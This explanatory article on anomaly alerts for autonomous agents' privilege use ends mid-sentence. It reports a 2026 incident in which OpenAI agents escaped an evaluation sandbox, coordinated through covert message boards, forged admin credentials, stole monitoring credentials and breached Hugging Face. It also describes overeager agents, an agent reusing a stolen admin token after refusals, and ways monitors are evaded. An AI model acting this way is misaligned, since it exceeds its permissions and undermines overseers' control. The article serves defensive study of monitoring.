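# Anomaly alerts on privilege use by autonomous agents

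## Roles, credentials and audit logs

A monitoring system sends an anomaly alert on privilege use when an identity in an organisation's computer systems uses its access rights in a way that does not fit its past behaviour. Security teams set such alerts on employees, ordinary programs and now autonomous agents, which are AI systems, usually built around a large language model, that receive a task in words and choose which commands to run and which services to contact. On 19 July 2026, such an alert, about what OpenAI described as "unusual identity-related API call activity", started the inquiry that linked the company's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

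Understanding such an alert requires some knowledge of how computer systems identify a caller and what they record about it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents in detail how its systems do this, and other large systems work similarly.

### Principals, roles and sessions

A program uses a service by sending it requests, known as API calls, through its application programming interface (API), the fixed set of operations it accepts. The sender signs each call with a credential, a secret key belonging to an identity, and the service takes the signature as proof of who is calling. The identity the system records as the caller is the principal, which can be a person, a service or an agent.

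A role is a named set of permissions that a principal takes on temporarily. A user account belongs to one person, but AWS's *IAM roles* (Identity and Access Management) describes a role as intended for anyone who needs it, with no password or permanent key of its own. The role's trust policy lists the principals that may take it on, and its permissions policy lists what they may do once they have it. A user who takes on a role gives up their own permissions until they leave it.

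A session is one period of using a role. The system issues temporary credentials when the session starts, and they expire when it ends. AWS allows sessions of up to 12 hours, or one hour when a principal uses one role to take on a second, which AWS calls role chaining. The credentials' short lifetime limits the damage if they are stolen. However, a hundred workloads (programs or jobs running on the system) can act under one role name, and AWS's *Analyze and understand IAM role usage with Amazon Detective* says that roles can make it harder to determine who performed an action.

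Administrators might grant a role more permissions than it requires, as AWS acknowledges. AWS therefore provides data on when each role last used its access, so that administrators can remove permissions nobody needs. The data cover individual actions only for some services. The access check before a call considers only the permissions granted, whereas an anomaly detector compares the call with a baseline, which is a record or model of past behaviour. For example, if a role has had permission to read every stored password for a year but has never read one, its first such call passes the access check, and only the comparison with the past year shows that the call is unusual.

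### Calls that manage a system and calls that use its data

An audit log is a service's own record of who made which call, when, from where and with what result. CloudTrail, the audit log of AWS, separates management events from data events. Management events record operations that manage the system, such as creating a user, changing a policy, issuing a token or turning on a log. Data events record operations on the system's contents, such as reading a file or writing a row in a database table. Engineers also call these control plane and data plane operations, and AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* gives both pairs of terms.

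CloudTrail does not log data events, such as file reads, unless the customer turns them on. These events often come in high volumes, and AWS warns that logging them can incur additional charges. An account's default log can therefore show that a new user was created but not that the user then read ten thousand files.

Some calls that read data are logged as management events. One example is `GetSecretValue`, which fetches a stored password or key from the AWS service Secrets Manager. CloudTrail records every call to Secrets Manager, according to AWS, and GuardDuty, the AWS threat-detection service, bases its findings about `GetSecretValue` on management events.

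Security teams watch most closely the API calls that query, create or change identities, credentials or permissions. A new credential or wider permission can allow many further actions, sometimes including obtaining still more access, whereas reading a file exposes only that file. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* matches such calls to the stages of an attack. `ListAccessKeys` and `GetRolePolicy` belong to discovery, when an intruder works out what is within reach. `GetSecretValue` belongs to credential access, and `CreateAccessKey` to persistence, the attempt to keep a way in. By default, GuardDuty gives anomalous discovery calls a low severity and the other two groups a medium one. Administrators and deployment scripts make the same calls in ordinary work, so AWS says the credentials may be compromised if the activity is unexpected.

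### One agent's calls and the record of the last

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise last month's refunds from a single file. The agent's process calls `AssumeRole` for the role `report-writer`, with the session name `run-4471`, and receives temporary credentials that last an hour. The agent reads the file and finds that the totals do not add up. It lists the account's users to find someone in charge of billing, then requests the billing database's password to check the figures at the source. The request succeeds because an engineer, to save time, once gave `report-writer` permission to read all secrets.

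Of these four calls, three reach the log under CloudTrail's default settings. The file read is a data event and goes unrecorded. The record of the password request would contain, among other things:

| Part of the record | CloudTrail field | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `type` and `arn`, within `userIdentity` | `AssumedRole`; `assumed-role/report-writer/run-4471` |
| Session | session name; `creationDate` | `run-4471`; 2 March 2026, 10:12:05 UTC |
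| Call | `eventSource` and `eventName` | Secrets Manager; `GetSecretValue` |
| Target | `requestParameters` | `secretId`: `billing-db-password` |
| Source address | `sourceIPAddress` | `192.0.2.44` |
| Client | `userAgent` | `aws-cli/2.13.5 Python/3.11.4` |
| Result | `errorCode`; `responseElements` | absent; null |
| Time | `eventTime` | 2 March 2026, 10:14:37 UTC |

The entries for principal and session follow the format in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The type `AssumedRole` means that the caller used temporary credentials from a role. Whoever opens the session supplies the session name, which appears at the end of the longer identifier. If a launcher passes `test` every time, the name doesn't help investigators tell its sessions apart. The creation date is when the system issued the temporary credentials. The record can also include the ID of the temporary key, though AWS may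 leave it blank for security reasons. The `sourceIdentity` field holds the original identity behind a session, even across a chain of roles, but only if an administrator has set the system up to collect it. According to AWS, investigators can use the separate record of the earlier `AssumeRole` call to trace the session to the service or account that opened it.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the other fields. The call consists of the service and the operation, and the target appears among the parameters the caller sent. The source address is the network address the request came from. Agents in one data centre may share it if their traffic leaves through a common gateway. The client is the software that sent the request, in this case Amazon's command-line tool. The field's name in CloudTrail, `userAgent`, is an old term for client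 software and doesn't refer to AI agents. The client supplies the field's text, so a caller can falsify it.

CloudTrail has no field for success, so an investigator has to infer whether a call succeeded. If a call fails, its record normally includes an error code and a description of the error, such as a refusal for lack of permission. These fields are absent if the call succeeds. The record usually also includes the service's response if the call changes something, but the response field is null for calls that only read. An investigator can therefore establish that the agent obtained the password, even though the log doesn't contain it.

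The time field records when the service completed the request, by the clock of the machine that handled it. CloudTrail does not write log entries in order, so an investigator has to sort them by this field to see that the agent requested the password about two and a half minutes after it took on the role.

None of these fields records the task, the instruction or the agent's reason. The log shows the request for a password but not the refund totals that failed to add up. An intruder using the same temporary credentials would have produced the same entry, except perhaps for the source address and the client. If anyone kept the missing information, the instruction would be in the system that launched the agent, and the steps that led to the request would be in the transcript of the run. CloudTrail can log some calls to the services that support agents, including their tools, sessions and memory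 stores, but AWS classes these as data events, which the default log omits.

### Events, anomalies, alerts and incidents

An event is the record of a single activity. The refund task produced three events, and most events in any log are routine. An anomaly is activity that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. If no session of `report-writer` has ever contacted Secrets Manager, the password request is an anomaly, even if the agent's owner ordered it.

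An alert is the notice a detector sends when activity meets its condition. One alert may cover several events. According to AWS, for example, a GuardDuty finding can cover a series of related calls that one identity makes close together. An incident is a harmful or unauthorised act serious enough that the organisation has to respond, and someone has to establish that it happened. If the agent copied the billing database to a public website, that would be an incident with or without an alert. If the owner had asked the agent to check the figures against the database, an alert about the password request would be a false alarm, even though the detector had worked as designed.

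### Agents compared with programs and employees

A fixed program makes only the calls written into it. A nightly backup job, for example, contacts the same storage service every night, so its first call to any other service is worth investigating. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*, a detection rule from the search and security software company Elastic, applies this logic to agents on AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service for them. An agent's role normally calls only the language model, the hosting service itself and a few services for logs and metrics. The rule sends a high-severity alert the first time the role successfully calls a service that is not on the rule's list of expected services.

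Elastic wrote the rule to detect an attacker who extracts the temporary credentials from the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which its code runs, and uses them elsewhere. Activity with the stolen credentials is logged under the role's own name, so the sign of theft is the use of an unfamiliar service. But an agent produces similar log entries when its developers have just connected it to a new service, and Elastic lists that case as the false positive to check for.

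The rule suits agents with a narrow set of tools. An agent with a command shell and network access composes its calls at run time, in response to what it finds, as the refund agent did. Its next call may not have appeared in any earlier run, and nobody can look it up in the source code beforehand.

Employees improvise too, but each has a working routine and can answer questions. In the AWS article on Amazon Detective, a tool for investigating alerts, a user named Sara switches off an audit log. She had taken on the same role before, from Bellevue and Ashburn, and the new calls came from a familiar location, so AWS infers that her credentials are very unlikely to have been stolen. This inference is weak for an agent, because a hosted agent may run in the same data centre whether it keeps to its task or strays from it, and an intruder who has taken over its sandbox would issue commands from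 there too.

Agents also run in many copies at once. OpenAI reports that its research environment gave each run its own isolated container, but that many runs shared one credential for the internal store of software packages. An action that is rare in any one run can then appear every day in the role's log, and a hundred copies doing ordinary work can produce a surge in calls that no single copy would.

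Running many copies of an agent multiplies the volume of calls, and each copy can work much faster than a person. OpenAI writes that collectives of agents can find gaps in security controls "with machine speed and comprehensiveness". Elastic runs its rule every five minutes, so an agent that makes one call a second makes 300 calls between runs.

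## The alerts around the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's security staff received alerts about the company's own agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026. The breach of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report of 26 August, which gives times in UTC.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The sandbox had no direct route to the internet, but the agents could use their shared credential to fetch software from Artifactory, the internal package store.

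ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own testing. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI concludes that the agents looked for ready-made answers and inferred that Hugging Face might host some.

### Signals in May and June

People noticed the behaviour before any alert that OpenAI reports. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking whether another agent could supply it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what it did with these observations.

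Also on 26 May, agents in another OpenAI research workload picked up Hugging Face users' access tokens that were exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and a relay for web traffic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers more than six weeks later, in July, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two incidents.

At 20:15 on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator access to Artifactory, and by 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts there. The next day, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool sent an alert about a port sweep in the research environment. A port sweep searches a network for machines that accept a certain kind of connection, and intruders often run one before choosing a target. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised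 message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

This alert came a day after the agents gained administrator access. It described real misuse, and responders matched it to the right evaluation. The decision that followed was the weak point, and OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like a by-product of the assigned work. The responders also seem to have missed the new administrator accounts, since OpenAI first reports finding such an account on 5 July.

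### The outage of 4 July and the restart

The run continued, and from 29 June agents could execute their own commands inside Artifactory. Their traffic grew so heavy that Artifactory became unavailable late on 4 July.

OpenAI gives two slightly different accounts of how the investigation began. According to the body of the report, OpenAI's monitoring systems triggered an alert on 5 July and responders investigated. According to the table of events, responders restoring the service noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. Both accounts can be true, but it is unclear whether the monitoring systems or the responders noticed first. Either way, agents had by then held administrator access for almost nine days, and the investigation began only after the agents had overloaded the store.

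This time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands, which together indicated that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident was opened. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

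These repairs dealt with a compromised server but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or know what the communication between agents meant. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and an internal team had seen it in use a month earlier, but this information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart.

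At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt Artifactory. By 16:01 they had a new message board, this time made of folder names. OpenAI also says that the research model behind these agents had been trained during the weeks when the first board and the first internet route were open, so the observation in late May may be more important than it looked. Stopping one evaluation in June would have ended one run. Closing the board in May might have kept the model from practising on it, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the breach.

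### The breach of 11 to 13 July

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for other agents to use. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings to an agent, including credentials for the production systems that serve the company's users. At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server, the first confirmed case of this.

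The agents then ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained root access, or full control, on at least one production machine. They reached administrator-equivalent access to one Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an organisation's programs in containers, and created a privileged container in another. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging and private network, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

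OpenAI reports no alert from its own systems during these days. On the morning of 13 July, agents also ran code inside the rebuilt Artifactory, stole its key for signing access tokens and forged an administrator credential. No reported alert covers those actions either.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

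### 19 July by the clock

The third alert, about unusual identity-related calls, concerned roles associated with the research Artifactory. OpenAI describes two evaluation runs that attacked its infrastructure that day. In one, agents escaped from an Artifactory container and took control of the machine beneath it. In the other, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI lists these events, among others, after the alert:

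| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool sends the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents steal pipeline tokens and read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root access on a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged container in the cluster | 4 h 32 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
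| 17:34 | An agent completes its assigned ExploitGym challenge | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included Artifactory's master keys, as well as sensor credentials for the monitoring tool that had sent the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the tool. At an unstated time, the agents also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

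The alert came 7 days, 19 hours and 56 minutes after the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server. Confidential settings had first leaked about eleven and a half hours before that command. The intrusion had been over for days by the time of the alert, so even an instant response on 19 July could not have limited it.

For the events inside OpenAI, the alert was early enough to be useful because it preceded the worst of that day's escalation: the theft of the secrets, the control of a host machine and the new administrator account. Stopping the runs within two hours might have prevented all three. Responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin, and an agent completed its challenge three minutes before they began.

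The hour may have played a part, since 12:03 UTC was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI has not described how it staffed its on-call rota or where its responders were, so this is only a possible explanation.

OpenAI saw no sign on 19 July that the activity was related to Hugging Face. The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared their evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

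The company writes that the agents' actions against its infrastructure on 19 July "were not part of, and did not contribute to, the chain of events" behind the breach. It includes them because they triggered the alert that began the response. In one of the two runs, however, agents forged their administrator credentials from key material that earlier agent activity associated with the incident had left in Artifactory's cache.

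Containing the breach took much longer than making the first stops. In the early hours of 20 July, responders shut down six containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The same day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the breach, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had initially overlooked from the same model family.

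### What OpenAI has not disclosed about the alert

OpenAI has published the time of the 19 July alert and a one-line description of its subject, but not the detection rule. "Identity-related" could cover anything from a request to list users to a change of permissions. The word "roles" is also ambiguous, because both Artifactory and the cloud it runs on assign permissions to identities. OpenAI does not say which of the two runs set off the alert. The alert is the first event it dates to 19 July, so the trigger does not appear in the timeline.

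The baseline is also unknown. Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May, so a baseline drawn from those weeks could have included their misuse as normal activity. A baseline drawn only from the period after the rebuild would have covered about two weeks, and much of that activity came from agents already using the store as a message board. Without knowing which baseline was used, nobody outside OpenAI can tell why the calls of 19 July stood out when the forged administrator credential of 13 July apparently did not.

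OpenAI does not report the alert's severity or when a person first read it. During the gap of 5 hours and 34 minutes, a low-priority alert could have sat in a queue through a Sunday morning, which would call for better ranking of alerts. Responders could equally have opened it at once and spent five hours working out what they were looking at, which would call for better ways to trace activity to a run.

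OpenAI also doesn't say how many alerts its staff handled that day or that month, and it refers in one place to "alerts on July 19" and in others to a single alert. Three alerts would be hard to overlook if they were the only ones in four weeks, but staff could easily have misjudged them among several thousand, which would make the advice of 27 June more understandable. One success is also not enough to calculate the rule's precision, the share of its alerts that describe real misuse.

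### The dispute over the missed signals

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In response, it is writing down which agent behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also deciding who may pause a run, and has introduced new rules for paging staff.

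OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since OpenAI found that the models were often explicit in their reasoning about cheating. But the company is assessing its own system in hindsight, and it does not say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised. The events of 27 June are a further reason for caution, because a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the run.

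Officials began to criticise OpenAI before it published these details. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent the company a letter on behalf of a coalition of states. The letter cited a Reuters report whose sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week. The times OpenAI later published confirmed this. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition has 15 states and blames a lack of safeguards and oversight. The announcement also says that OpenAI had "released" the model, but OpenAI describes it as an internal prototype.

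Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the breach in the autumn, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI deliberately switched off its cybersecurity classifiers and failed to supervise the agents adequately during the test. OpenAI agrees that it ran the test without those classifiers, so the dispute is about whether the supervision was adequate. A company spokesman called the suit baseless but acknowledged that the incident was serious.

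California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had an investigation under way when he served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring and says that in the weeks before the breach the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable".

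OpenAI's own report supports a good deal of the allegation. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and saw agents using Artifactory to move through the network in June, but did not stop the activity. As for the misuse of other parties' resources, the report confirms that agents used Hugging Face accounts in May but does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time. For 11 to 13 July, OpenAI reports no signal that its staff could have ignored. "Ignored or missed" covers all of these cases, but the remedy is clearer authority to stop a run where staff already know, and better detectors where they don't.

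The state's account of the discovery conflicts with OpenAI's. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert of 19 July came first, responders began stopping runs the same day, and OpenAI approached Hugging Face on 20 July. The accounts may be partly compatible, since OpenAI could have known on 19 July that its agents were attacking its own systems but needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish that they had attacked Hugging Face too. If the complaint is right, though, the alert mattered much less to the discovery than OpenAI's report suggests. The introduction to the complaint does not identify where OpenAI made the claim.

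The lawsuit also presents the breach as part of a longer series of incidents. The state puts the number of times that agents escaped OpenAI's control during testing at more than 80, a figure it says the company itself gave to Bonta's office. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the company had made 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80-plus cases are self-reported and should not be read as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the breach. If staff knew of this at the time, it belongs among the early signals. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set of incidents.

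In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI cited its efforts since July to understand and address the behaviour, but did not discuss the decisions of May and June. No court had ruled on any of the state's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

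In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint as summarised in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nothing published so far connects this ability with the two weeks between the alerts of 5 and 19 July. An investigator would still want proof that the detectors were working before concluding that those weeks were uneventful.

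## Forbidden, unusual and unintended use of privilege

An anomaly alert doesn't establish whether the access policy allowed the call or whether the person who set the agent's task wanted it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an accurate alert about a port sweep but still had to decide whether the run should continue.

### Three properties of a call

A call is forbidden if the access policy in force denies it. It is unusual if it is improbable for the role, given the role's past calls. It is unintended if it falls outside what the task's owner wanted, the owner being the person or team that set the task. Each property can occur without the other two, as in these calls by agents using the role `report-writer`:

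| Call | Forbidden | Unusual | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night an agent tries to save its report to an archive, as instructed, although an administrator withdrew the permission a month ago | Yes | No | No |
| The owner asks for a one-off check against the billing database, and an agent requests the password for the first time | No | Yes | No |
| For months an agent has opened the file of customers' home addresses while preparing a report that needs only refund totals | No | No | Yes |

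Calls like the one in the last row are possible because permissions are often wider than any one task requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents in finance that helped with customer identity checks and had broad service-account permissions. The access system could not tie a credential to a single agent's task. Nobody had abused the tools, but an agent could do more than any one case required.

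Whether a call is unusual depends on who makes it. *LEGION* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for security investigations, gives each of 60 job titles at an invented healthcare company its own normal rates of activity. Among four of those roles, the rate of administrative actions ranges from 0.03 a day (about once a month) to 0.5 a day (once every two days).

Intention is the hardest property to determine, because an owner can want a result without wanting every means of reaching it. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local social media site. The interface had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access to the machine, and then changed the time. The result met the task's requirements, but OpenAI treats the method as out of bounds. It also concedes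 that this boundary is difficult to draw in training, since developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

An operation may not reveal whether it was permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty scenarios in which an agent requests one fixed operation, down to the amount and the recipient, in four contexts, two with valid permission and two without. For instance, a refund is legitimate while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager has withdrawn it. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently and all agreed on 186, so people can usually tell the cases apart if they see the evidence of permission. The software could carry out the refund in either case, so an enforced access policy would not necessarily separate them.

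### Four hard cases

OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in Artifactory with the shared credential that the company had given them. OpenAI says they did so "without exploiting a vulnerability", so the access policy permitted the notes. Yet OpenAI calls the channels "unauthorized" in its summary of the incident. Both statements can be true, because "unauthorized" can mean forbidden or unintended, and the notes were only unintended. They were probably also unusual in mid-May and became less so as more agents joined in.

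OpenAI trains its models to pass work to one another through a collaboration tool it provides, but it had not intended them to use the improvised channel. An access policy can capture part of that intention. In early July, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request that agents could make to Artifactory, which made some unintended calls forbidden. The agents then put their messages into folder names. A policy that allows an agent to create folders cannot easily rule out names that carry messages.

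A new task can require a service that the role has never called. If the owner asks for the refund report in French and an administrator has approved a translation service, the first call to that service is unusual but neither forbidden nor unintended. Elastic's rule for agent roles could raise a false alarm on that call. The call is harder to classify if the owner never thought about how the agent would translate the report. The owner may have no view on whether customers' names can be sent to an outside company until somebody asks, and until then the call is neither clearly intended nor clearly unintended.

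An agent can also repeat an unwanted call until it looks normal. Suppose a detector alerts when a call has occurred on fewer than 5% of the previous 30 days, and an agent starts fetching the billing password every morning. The figure is 0 out of 30 on the first morning and 1 out of 30, or 3.3%, on the second. On the third it reaches 2 out of 30, or 6.7%, and the alerts stop. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, calls this weakness baseline normalisation. The call remains unintended however often the agent makes it, unless the owner learns of it and decides to keep it.

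In the last case, an agent misspells the name of a storage folder, requests another team's folder by mistake and is refused. The call is forbidden, and it is also unintended because the owner did not want that folder read, but the agent was trying to do its assigned work. The definition therefore has to describe the call, not the agent's motive, so that investigators can classify a call without first establishing why the agent made it.

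A run of refusals is more informative than a single one, since one refused request could be a mistake. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a gate refused destructive requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried seven times to use an administrative function for deleting calendar data. The agent said in its final message that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Switching to a stronger credential after a refusal is hard to explain as a mistake. Elastic's rule covers only successful calls, so it would have missed all seven attempts.

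### The argument for anomaly alerts

The case for anomaly alerts rests on three premises: misuse of a role differs from normal use, the difference appears in the log, and the baseline represents intended use. If all three hold, an improbable call deserves attention even when nobody has seen that kind of misuse before. Signatures of known attacks miss attacks that use legitimate tools and valid credentials. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) calls behaviour-based detection the only way to see such attacks, but a reviewer can also compare a call with the task.

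Misuse is most likely to look different from ordinary work when the identity has a narrow job. *ProvAgent* (2026), which describes an intrusion detection system, starts from the hypothesis that entities with the same identity behave alike. If a process identified as a web server starts searching through files, its behaviour contradicts its identity. But misuse can also look like ordinary work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, pairs an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script in the same shell and connects to the network in the same pattern. Only the remote service differs, so a rule that ignores the service has to flag both or neither.

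Defenders of anomaly alerts can reply that misuse seldom consists of one call. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* concedes that behavioural detectors alert far too often on their own, but reports that their signals become precise once a system weights them by rarity, adds them up for each identity and carries them across links between identities. This should help detect a multi-step break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it does little to catch a refund issued after the manager has withdrawn the delegation, because that takes only a single ordinary call.

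The premise about the log fails when the deciding fact, such as the owner's instruction, is stored elsewhere. The obvious remedy is to collect that fact. *Detecting Shadow AI* distinguishes its agent from the twin by adding the address range of the language-model service to the evidence. Jing and colleagues gave eight automated reviewers the evidence of permission along with the request, and two of the reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. A reviewer designed to spot unsafe content allowed 72 of the 80 operations that lacked permission, so the reviewer also has to check for permission.

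Even then, reviewers make mistakes when the permissions are complicated. The most accurate model was right on 99.1% of 1,215 requests taken from public examples of two access-policy systems. Another model, which had made no errors on the scenarios, wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. It denied one employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself because it missed an indirect grant.

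The premise about the baseline is the weakest for agents, because a record of past calls doesn't show which calls anyone wanted. Past misuse becomes part of the baseline as normal behaviour, and new work falls outside it. *ProvAgent* deals with the first problem by building its baseline from harmless activity collected in controlled environments. This is probably the best available solution, and it suits a web server, whose duties change little. But a controlled trial of an agent covers only the tasks someone thought to include, so a cleaner baseline may also produce more alerts about legitimate new work.

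### Comparing each call with the task

Another approach is to check whether the stated task warrants each call. Anthropic does this in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents that prompted the design. After an authentication error, one agent began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

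In auto mode, a second model reviews each action that could do real damage before it runs. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to approve a bad action, and tool output, which might contain hostile instructions. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

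Anthropic also tried a reviewer that was given only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is fairly direct evidence that giving a reviewer information about the task reduces false alarms but makes it miss more misuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The same article describes an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing data that tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. A reviewer could see that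 mismatch from the request alone, without any history of the role.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called auto-review. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. However, auto-review examines calls that need elevated permissions, so it might never have examined a note that an agent left using its ordinary credential.

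### An audit based on intent graphs

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tests a stricter version of the idea. The study's main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Before the agent starts, a language model receives the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of every available tool. It receives nothing that the agent later reads, so text planted there cannot widen the plan. The model then writes an intent graph, a plan made of goals. Each goal has a set of permitted tools and, where the request specifies them, conditions on the arguments, such as a named recipient. Links between goals show which must come first.

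Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph, in a median of 5.7 millionths of a second:

1. If the tool is not in the plan, or an earlier step is still missing, the code blocks the call.
2. If the arguments break the plan's conditions, the code flags the call.
3. If the call would unlock a step with high administrative privileges, the code blocks it. This check never caught a malicious call in the tests.
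4. If the call reuses text from a call that failed a check in the previous 30 seconds, the code flags it.

In one test, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people attending a networking event, along with a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, which the agent tries to follow. The audit blocks the `send_email` call because it is not in the plan, but allows the two legitimate lookups.

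The test data come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Shavit replayed the logs of 629 attacked runs by a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, in which 300 attacks had succeeded, and reported the main results on 76 tasks held back from development. The full audit cut the attack success rate on these from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of harmless tasks. The next table counts an attack as stopped if the audit catches its first harmful step, which gives slightly lower success rates:

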